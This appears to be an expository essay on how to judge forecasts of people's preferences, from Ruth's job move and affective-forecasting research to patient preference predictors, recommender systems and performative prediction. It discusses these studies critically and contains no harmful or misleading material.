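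After a month, Ruth is lonely and slow at her work, and she wishes she had stayed. After a year she has friends and a promotion, is glad she came, and remembers the first month as an adventure. After ten years she still likes the job, but her parents, who live four hours away, have grown frail, and she regrets moving. Then a former colleague tells her that her old firm closed soon after she left and that almost everyone had to find work in other cities. She thinks it over and decides that moving was right after all.

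The table gives the Brier score of each forecast under each verdict. Lower is better.

| Verdict | Did the move suit her? | Model (0.8) | Ruth (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at one month | No | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| First month, as remembered after a year | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Regret at one year | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Satisfaction at ten years | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Regret at ten years | No | 0.64 | 0.16 |
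| Endorsement at ten years, after the news | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the winner changes. A researcher who chose which later judgment to count after seeing the answers could make either forecaster win. Ruth and the model may not have disagreed, since her forecast could have been about the first few months and the model's about the long run.

The table omits repeat choice because Ruth never gets the same offer again. That criterion is more practical for films, restaurants and holidays.

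### Experience and memory

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished how an experience feels from how people remember it. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a paper on heroin and cocaine, sets out his terms. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, total utility is the sum of instant utility over time, and remembered utility is the person's overall judgment afterward.

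*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which the second and third differed. People held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, but less so. When they could choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

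Kahneman explained this with the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 study that *From Experience to Memory* summarizes, people moved a slider to show how they felt while watching short film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of the peak and final moments predicted the overall ratings best.

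A model that predicted people's choices in the cold-water experiment would have passed if judged by repeat choice or remembered satisfaction, but failed if judged by satisfaction at the time. The first two aren't independent confirmations, because people presumably chose the longer trial based on how they remembered it. Which of the three matters most depends on the case. Someone who climbs a mountain mainly to have climbed it isn't making a mistake even if most of the day is miserable. For a daily commute, how it feels at the time probably matters more.

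These experiments lasted minutes. A year in a job has many peaks and no obvious end, so the rule may not describe how Ruth would remember hers.

### Forecasting feelings

If people forecast their own feelings badly, a model should easily do better. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) argue that people generally know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long. They usually overestimate both, an error known as the impact bias. They sometimes make the opposite mistake, as when shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

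The main criticism concerns which later judgment researchers counted as the right answer. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time later. When that time comes, researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people were instead predicting how they would feel when thinking about the event.

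They tested this with 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. Their predictions were the same whether the question asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After the election, McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy with the result as predicted. Predictions correlated with later feelings at 0.89 when the later question was about the result and at 0.30 when it was about happiness in general.

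The figure of 0.89 overstates how well individual students knew themselves. It pools the supporters of both candidates, so anyone who knew whom a student supported could have predicted much of the difference. Still, the gap between 0.89 and 0.30 shows how much the result depended on the later question.

In a second study, at least three quarters of the students asked to predict how happy they would be in general said they thought the question was about the election. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 studies by other researchers. The table shows how much people overestimated their feelings, in standard deviations, so 0 means no overestimate on average.

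| Later question | Asked right after the event | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| About feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| About the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. According to Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, their recalculation raised the −0.01 to 0.50 (0.35 without the most disputed studies) and the 0.37 to 0.53. If those figures are right, people overestimate even how strongly they will feel about the event itself. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness.

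One dispute was about whether two minutes counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading all of it. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and answered at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the prediction. Others watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and answering, and their average was 2.93, so the short pause made a fairly good forecast look poor.

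A model could therefore appear to know people better than they know themselves by using a simple rule. If Ruth predicts how happy she will be a year after moving, and the model predicts that she will be about as happy as she is now, the model will probably be closer. The rule relies only on the general fact that most events have little lasting effect on overall happiness. Ruth may also have taken the question to be about how she will feel when she thinks about the move, and predicted that accurately.

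Accuracy also depends on which aspect of a feeling people forecast. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than the frequency or duration. Medical students who were better at predicting intensity were also more satisfied with their hospital training programs several months later. This is one of the few of these studies to examine a real career decision, though it does not prove that good forecasts led to good choices.

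### Verdicts that drift after the choice

People get used to things, so their judgment of a change can depend on when they are asked. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they reported then. Moving into a home they had bought was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers systematically overestimated the long-term gain. A model that predicted a large benefit might look right soon after the move and wrong five years later.

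Adaptation can also hide what people still think about an event. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were no different from before, yet they reported intense sadness, anxiety and anger about the attacks. Anyone who looked only at the diaries would conclude that the attacks had hardly mattered to these people.

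While adaptation weakens good and bad feelings alike, rationalization pushes verdicts toward approval. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), students learned to take and print photographs, then each chose one of two prints to keep. Only some could swap prints during the next few days. Those who could not swap came to like their print more, relative to the one they had given up, than those who could. Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to their feelings.

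Gilbert and Ebert ruled out the possibility that the students who knew their choice was final had chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, with art posters, people made their choice before learning whether they could change it. Again, only those with a final choice came to like their poster more. Both experiments were small, with 25 and 29 people reporting their actual feelings. Most people in another group, who read about the poster experiment, said they would prefer the version that allowed a swap.

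People might therefore later approve more of purchases suggested by a shopping assistant that steered them toward sales with no returns than by one that recommended the same goods with a refund period, even if the first assistant predicted their tastes no better. Most people may also approve of their decision later, whatever they chose. If 80% of people who accept a distant job are glad a year later, and so are 80% of those who turn one down, a model that predicts approval for everyone is right 80% of the time but doesn't help anyone decide whether to go.

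### When the choice changes the chooser

Ruth's regret at ten years came partly from a change in what she cared about, which is a kind of change people may not expect. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 people, who said they had changed more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. They called this the end-of-history illusion. It suggests that Ruth would judge the offer by her present values, mistakenly assuming she will keep them.

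There is good evidence that people keep changing. According to *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, traits develop throughout life, although people tend to expect their own personality to stay much the same. People also report more change in their past than they predict for their future, but this gap is weaker evidence that their predictions are wrong, because they may exaggerate how much they have already changed.

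Some of them may also be right to expect little change. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait. The paper relates this to a meta-analysis in which openness rose until adolescence and then stayed level until old age. That finding supports their forecasts about openness better than their memories, since a 35-year-old's past ten years also came well after adolescence.

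Another problem is that people can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose someone thinks wealth is equally likely to become two points more or two points less important to them. Their best estimate of their future rating is their present one, so a researcher who subtracts one from the other will record that they expect no change. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* describes a study in which participants rated ten values for today and for ten years away, and also said directly how much they thought their values would change, so the study did not rely on subtraction alone.

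Even a perfect forecast of the change would leave open whether the earlier or the later judgment is right. In a 2006 essay on big decisions, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He had chosen badly by his earlier standards but well by his later ones. Ullmann-Margalit saw no neutral standpoint from which to say which judgment was right.

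L. A. Paul developed a related argument in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) explains her view that people want to make major choices by imagining what each future would be like for them. Paul argues that some experiences prevent this because people cannot know what the experience is like until they have it, and because it changes their core preferences. Even if they pictured the future correctly, they would not know how much they would value it. Her main example is becoming a parent.

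Mathony and Messerli reply that if transformative experiences were especially hard to imagine, people would be especially bad at forecasting their happiness after them. Using studies from the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues, they found an average error of 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones. But only four studies involved transformative experiences, compared with 44 for ordinary ones, so one more study could have changed the result considerably. The comparison also treats people's later happiness as the right answer, so it doesn't address the harder half of Paul's problem, which is whether the earlier self should have accepted that answer.

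Paul's own solution is that people should choose by whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. She calls the value of this discovery revelatory value, and it can be high even if the experience makes a person less happy. If this is what matters, later satisfaction is the wrong criterion. A researcher would have to ask whether Ruth wanted to find out how the move would change her, and she could answer that before she left.

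Someone facing such a choice could also rely on people who have already made it. Paul objects that we don't know which similarities between ourselves and our friends matter. A model might have an advantage over the person, because it could learn from thousands of cases which kinds of people were glad they became parents. But it would still be predicting the later self's verdict.

Another option is to consider what people want their own preferences to be. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these wants meta-preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and add that people also care about how their preferences change. Someone might welcome becoming more patient through raising a child but object to becoming more patient through hidden manipulation. Before the move, Ruth could state which changes in herself she would accept. Her earlier self would then have a say,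 though the move may change her meta-preferences too.

A model can correctly predict both that the hesitant man will be happy as a father and that he would hate the description of his future self. The difficulty starts when someone treats one of those predictions as knowledge of what is best for him.

### The option not taken

A claim that one option suits someone better compares two options, but people normally experience only one. Ruth can report how she likes her new job, but she has to guess how she would have felt had she stayed. The news about her old firm changed her verdict because it replaced part of that guess with a fact.

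Regret depends on the same comparison. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines it as the loss a person feels when the option they chose turns out worse than one they gave up. How much a person regrets a choice may not match how good it was, because they may imagine the alternative too favorably or never learn what they missed.

People's choices also determine which forecasts researchers can score. In *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), members of the film site MovieLens predicted how they would rate films they said they had not seen. Only 551 of their 26,020 predictions, about 2%, led to a usable rating at least a day later. People mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, so a forecast that someone would hate a film is rarely tested. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of rated films that were underrepresented,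 but this cannot show how people would have rated films they would never have watched.

Random assignment can supply the missing comparison for groups. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not decide about a major change, such as leaving a job, to let a coin toss decide. People whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than people whose toss came up against it. The result is an average over undecided people and doesn't show which of them should have stayed as they were.

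Researchers could test a model's knowledge of individuals by adding its sealed predictions to such an experiment. If the model knows who would be better off moving, people who happen to get the option it favors should later judge the outcome more favorably than people who happen to get the other one. Each person needs to experience only one option, because the test compares groups.

### Clicks, ratings and considered preferences

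People who build recommender systems have to choose a criterion, and they usually choose clicks, purchases or viewing time. These measure revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do. Ratings measure stated preferences, which are what people say they want or like. Franklin and colleagues report that many companies have dropped ratings from their systems because they predicted behavior less well. That is a good reason only if behavior is the right criterion.

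A 2025 audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference. Compared with a chronological feed, the platform's engagement-based ranking showed users more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. A model could therefore predict users' clicks accurately and still be wrong about what they wanted to see. Ranking by stated preference reduced the angry content but risked showing people more of their own side's views.

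Job recommenders have a wider range of criteria. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two randomized field experiments with recommendations based on job seekers' preferences, their applications and their chances of being hired. After the first experiment, the researchers added more information about preferences but kept hiring as the main objective. A job seeker might apply for one job, be more likely to get another, and be happiest in a third, so neither applications nor hires measure what someone thought of a job after doing it.

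On MovieLens, where the right answer was a member's later rating, members predicted better than the machines did. Chen and colleagues found that members' predictions correlated with their later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to all the information the machine had reduced the average squared error by 26%. Members presumably knew things that their past ratings did not show, such as how they had reacted to a trailer.

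The date and the scoring rule also mattered here. The trained recommenders put a member's films in order about as well as the member did. For ratings given months after the prediction, they did as well or better, although the member's predictions still had a higher correlation with those ratings.

Critics of relying on clicks often propose the more demanding standard of what the person would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. These idealized preferences would deal with some of Ruth's changes of mind, but Franklin and colleagues point out that the conditions are not neutral. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and they might reject a verdict reached by calm reflection. Also, nobody can have full information about a life they did not lead. In practice, researchers can test only a particular procedure, such as an hour with a written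 summary of how each option turned out, and they should describe the result as endorsement under that procedure.

### Choosing the verdict in advance

Researchers should fix the exact question and the date before anyone makes a forecast. "Will you be glad you moved?" is too vague, whereas "On March 1 next year, will you say that you would make the same choice again?" has a definite answer. If the question is about general happiness, researchers should explain that it covers all of life, not just moments when the person is thinking about the move.

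A large decision needs more than one verdict. A study of job moves could collect brief reports of satisfaction during the first year, then ask about regret and endorsement at one, five and ten years. The model and the person would each give a probability for every verdict. Researchers should name one verdict as the main test, because a long list gives a forecaster many chances to beat the other. If two forecasters were equally good and six verdicts were independent, the chance that a given forecaster would beat the other on at least one verdict is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98%. Real verdicts overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above half.

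Researchers could reasonably let participants help choose the main verdict. Before moving, Ruth could say whether she cares more about her first year or about how she will see the decision at fifty. Her choice would not be binding, since she might later reject that standard. Researchers should ask her about it again at the end.

Researchers should report disagreements between the verdicts, because an average would hide that a model was good at predicting satisfaction but bad at predicting regret. They should also report how often people's verdicts reversed between dates, and ask some questions twice within a few weeks to separate real reversals from ordinary inconsistency. Every table of scores should include the score of a simple rule that predicts everyone will approve of their choice, whatever it was.

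These rules assume that the person does not see the model's forecasts, since seeing them can change the person's later judgment. They also assume that the person will be able to make that judgment, but many patients who have lost the capacity to decide about their own treatment will not.

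## Models that predict patients' treatment choices

Doctors often have to choose a treatment for someone who is in a coma or has severe dementia. If the patient left no instructions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Medical researchers were therefore studying how well one person can predict another's wishes long before language models existed. Some now propose that a model should help or replace the surrogate.

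### How well relatives predict

In the standard test, a patient who can still make decisions answers questions about hypothetical illnesses. For example, one study asked patients whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke and unlikely to wake. A relative predicts the patient's answers without seeing them, and researchers count the matches.

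Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about 68% of the time. Those chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, although two studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that it did. The median accuracy in that second review, which covered predictions about dementia and similar conditions, was 71%.

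Calling surrogates barely better than chance, as some researchers do, is too harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would match half of all yes-or-no answers. But a rule that always gives the most common answer can predict a patient's choices better than people who know the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs answered questions about treatment for a stroke. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or older what their partners would want. The last row of the table comes from this study.

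| Decision | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a clinical trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Forgoing life-prolonging treatment if recovery is unlikely | 81.3% | 94.6% |

Surrogates in the stroke study showed little ability to identify patients with unusual preferences. They identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug and two of the 19 who wanted the procedure. Across the study's four scenarios, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

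The Swiss partners could also answer that they had no idea, and about 10% did so on the question in the table. Of those who made a prediction, about 91% were right, which is still below the score of the simple rule. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who said "very well" averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than those who said they knew little.

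### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that used no information about the patient. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In scenarios taken from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%. The scenarios were easier than average, and many gave no percentages, so the researchers had to decide whether descriptions such as "unlikely" met the 1% threshold.

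According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. A large survey would record people's age, education, religion, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A doctor could then enter an incapacitated patient's details and get the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had already suggested that doctors could show such a prediction to the surrogate, use it in place of the surrogate, or follow it only for people who had asked for this in advance.

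*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) presented the first machine-learning versions, three models that used data on 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

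In Meier and colleagues' sample of couples from that survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in the full sample, predicting that everyone wanted it would have been right about 63% of the time, so the best model was only about seven percentage points more accurate. That may still help a doctor who has no other information.

### Training a model on the patient's own words

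In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text by or about one patient. The text could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. They call the resulting model the P4.

In one example, a 26-year-old woman, S, is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. A group-based predictor might report that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding. A model trained on her own writing might predict that she would probably want it. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much she would want her family to decide.

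In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size and no comparison scores for relatives or a simple rule. The prototype suggests choices to its users, so some of that agreement may come from people accepting its suggestions.

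In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 new ones with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then leveled off.

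However, the 50 patients were synthetic, and the researchers had generated their choices from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a conference abstract on kidney transplants, describes earlier results of about 70% as predictions of average choices, based on data in which patients had similar preferences. It calls predicting individual differences an open question. A personalized predictor would have to predict those differences, because S's family already has a fair idea of what most people would want.

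### How stable treatment wishes are

An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. It is useful only if their wishes last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients had stable wishes, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably.

More recent evidence suggests that patients' preferences are less stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Changes were often associated with patients' health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis.

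Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency. The review counted any change during a study, and studies that asked more often found more people who changed. Suppose a patient never really changes their mind but gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question only 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that their answer changes at least once is 18% if researchers ask twice and 52% if they ask seven times, the most that any of these studies asked.

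Stability also depends on the question. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of different goals three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% were consistent about goals such as comfort and independence, but only 61% were consistent about extending life. Extending life is the goal most relevant to resuscitation and breathing machines, so a directive may be least reliable for these life-or-death decisions.

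### When a model disagrees with an old directive

Suppose a patient refused breathing machines in a directive eight years ago, and a model trained on their recent messages predicts that they would now accept one. If the model is right, it has predicted the patient's present wishes better than the patient did when they wrote the directive, before the illness, grandchildren and conversations that followed. But the patient might have given the same answer as the model if someone had asked them the day before they lost consciousness.

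When the directive and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the patient's present wish, so whichever is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements. Suppose the directive is right 80% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree 38 times, and the directive is right in 24 of those. If the directive is so old that it is right only 65% of the time, the model is right in most of the disagreements.

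Researchers could measure both figures in people who can still answer. They would recruit people who wrote their directives at different times, seal the model's predictions, and ask the participants what they want now. They should also test a version of the model given only material from before the directive, to see whether its accuracy comes from insight into the person or from newer information.

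Even if a model predicted a patient's choices more accurately than their advance directive, that would not automatically justify following the model instead. A directive is partly a forecast, but it is also an instruction, and some people write one so that nobody will guess at their wishes later.

### The objection from wrong reasons

Philosophers have asked whether a correct prediction is enough to respect a patient. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the group-based predictor with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in town. That company's bus very likely hit her, yet most American courts would not hold the company liable on that evidence alone. Legal scholars generally want evidence specific to the case, such as a witness who saw the company's bus.

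Sharadin then imagines a hospital that overrides a patient's directive refusing palliative care, because 99.94% of people with the same characteristics want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but the example helps isolate what might be wrong with doing so. The patient can't complain that the hospital made them less likely to get what they wanted, because people are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, and we can set the percentage high enough that the prediction is more likely to be right than the directive. Nor can they complain that the hospital ignored the directive, if they wrote it only to get what they wanted. Many people will still feel that the patient has been wronged.

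Sharadin concludes that if this kind of evidence is a serious problem in court, it should worry us in hospitals too, and that if we can explain the worry away in one setting, we should do so in both.

The comparison is weaker when there is no directive. A court that finds the evidence inadequate can decline to hold the company liable, but a doctor has no neutral option, because withholding treatment is also a choice the patient may not have wanted. If the doctor would otherwise have to guess, it seems better to use statistics about similar people.

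A stronger version of the objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, is that a decision should rest only on reasons and evidence the patient used or would have used. S might have refused tube feeding because of her faith or because she had watched a grandparent die, but not because most women her age would refuse it.

Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If a husband accurately reports what his wife said she wanted, few people would object that he doesn't know why she wanted it. Patients themselves often struggle to explain their preferences, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that the reasons people do give may not be the ones behind their choices.

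Earp and colleagues also argue that a personalized predictor avoids much of the objection because it uses the patient's own words. It might, for instance, point to an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. His family could read the email and judge how much it matters. That seems an advantage over a percentage, provided that the email exists and influenced the prediction.

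But a model trained on a patient's words may not base its predictions on those words. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned model could instead reproduce views common in its original training data. It might then express an average opinion in the patient's style, which could mislead a family more than an openly statistical forecast would. Researchers could check for this by swapping patients' records, as in the tests of digital twins.

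Marchegiani (2026) doubts that personal data solves the problem, arguing that personalized predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, argues that the developers of any predictor must decide which information to include and how to weigh it. If there are several reasonable ways to do this, two defensible models could recommend different treatments for the same patient.

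Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Some would rather have their spouse decide than a computer, even if only the computer would choose correctly. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that using a predictor could violate this wish. Earp and colleagues propose asking people in advance and letting them decline. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

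### What imagined illness leaves untested

All these accuracy figures are for choices people made while they could answer questions, usually about an illness they didn't have. The Swiss survey asked whether people would want resuscitation in their current state of health. A model could predict that answer perfectly and still be wrong about what the same person would want after months of severe illness.

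Developers don't agree on what a predictor should predict. On a BMJ blog, a team that considered building one for resuscitation decisions asked whether to train it on the instruction in the patient's file, on what the patient would have wanted, or on what patient and doctor would have agreed after talking it over. Hospital records contain the instruction, but if nobody asked the patient properly, it may differ from the other two.

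Relatives' accuracy may also change outside the laboratory. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that surrogates could do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. A model would not have these difficulties, so the published comparisons might understate its advantage. But a relative at the bedside may have heard what the patient said last week, which a questionnaire completed years ago would not include.

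Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would record each patient's wishes shortly beforehand, compare them with predictions based on earlier data, and, if the patient recovers, ask again. Patients awaiting major surgery would be suitable because many will lose that capacity only temporarily.

Patients who died because doctors withheld treatment can't say whether they would have wanted it, so the answers collected after recovery will mostly come from survivors of treatment. If survivors tend to be glad they are alive, a model that predicts everyone wants treatment will look accurate. As with Ruth's job move, the experience may also have changed what they value.

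## How advice shapes the approval it is scored on

A model's advice may help produce the approval that is later taken as a sign that the model understood the person. Suppose an assistant recommends a job, the user takes it, and a year later they say it was the right choice. They might never have taken the job without the recommendation, and because they trusted the advice, they may have looked for reasons to be pleased. A company that counts their approval as a correct prediction may therefore be using an effect of the advice as evidence that the advice was well founded. The same problem arises when a patient survives a treatment that a model recommended and is glad of it.

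### An adviser that tosses a coin

Suppose people choose between two apartments and later say which one was right for them. Without advice, half endorse each apartment. Advice raises endorsement of the apartment the adviser names by 25 percentage points, to 75%. An adviser that tosses a coin to pick an apartment will therefore be scored as right 75% of the time without any information about the people it advises.

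If people forecast their own verdicts before hearing the advice and did no better than chance, they would be right 50% of the time. The coin, at 75%, would seem to predict their verdicts much better than they could themselves. If they forecast after hearing the advice, they could also score 75% by repeating whatever the adviser said. An adviser that always names the apartment with the higher commission would get the same score.

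An adviser with knowledge of the person can score higher, but influence makes its advantage look smaller. Suppose the 25 points arise because half of people adopt whichever option the adviser names, while the other half reach the verdict they would have reached without advice. The adviser is right about everyone in the suggestible half. If it predicts the other half's verdicts with accuracy *a*, its overall score is 0.5 + 0.5*a*.

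| Accuracy without influence | Score after giving advice |
|---|---|
| 50% (the coin) | 75% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Here, a score of 80% is only five points better than a coin flip would get. An adviser that knew people well and influenced nobody could also score 80%, so you can't tell the two advisers apart from the score alone.

A good model can also look bad because people act on its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to the hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction looks wrong.

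### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In its opening example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that outcomes follow the same distribution whichever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with settings θ. They measure a model by its average error on *D*(θ), which they call its performative risk.

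A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the outcomes the stable model produces. A company that keeps retraining its model on fresh data can stop once the model is stable, because retraining would return the same model.

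In the apartment example, suppose the adviser now displays a probability that the person will endorse apartment A. A forecast above 0.5 works as a recommendation of A, one below 0.5 as a recommendation of B, and one of exactly 0.5 has no effect.

| Forecast for A | Share who endorse A | Expected Brier score | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.1875 | yes | yes |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | yes | no |
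| 0.75 | 75% | 0.1875 | yes | yes |

All three forecasts are stable because each matches what happens after people see it. But 0.5, the only forecast that doesn't steer people, has the worst score. A developer who chose the model with the lowest performative risk would choose one that steers people, and the score would give no reason to steer them toward one apartment rather than the other.

A model can also be optimal without being stable. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' example, a person's records suggest which option they lean toward, and 60% of people endorse that option when they get no advice. Showing them a forecast *q* changes the share who endorse it to 0.6 + 0.25(*q* − 0.5).

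| Forecast shown | Share who endorse the option | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct if nobody saw it) | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 0.633 (stable) | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 0.70 (optimal) | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

A developer who starts with a forecast of 0.6 and repeatedly retrains on the results will move to 0.625, then 0.631, and settle at 0.633. The optimal forecast is higher and overstates the true share by five points. It still scores better because a forecast further from 0.5 influences people more, which makes their verdicts easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the accuracy lost by exaggerating. In general, if the lean is μ and the strength of influence is ε, the stable forecast exceeds 0.5 by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε).

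Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and small changes in the model do not change outcomes too much. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

The theory does not measure what a model knows about a person. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory includes no case in which nobody uses the model, so it cannot define the effect of using the model. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theory describes populations, not individuals. A 25-point shift could mean that advice completely determines the verdicts of half the people or slightly influences everyone's.

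### What accuracy means when forecasts shape events

Economists once doubted that public forecasts of social events could be accurate. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people who hear an economic forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can exist that remains correct after people react to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters who are allowed to randomize can find such predictions efficiently, however people respond.

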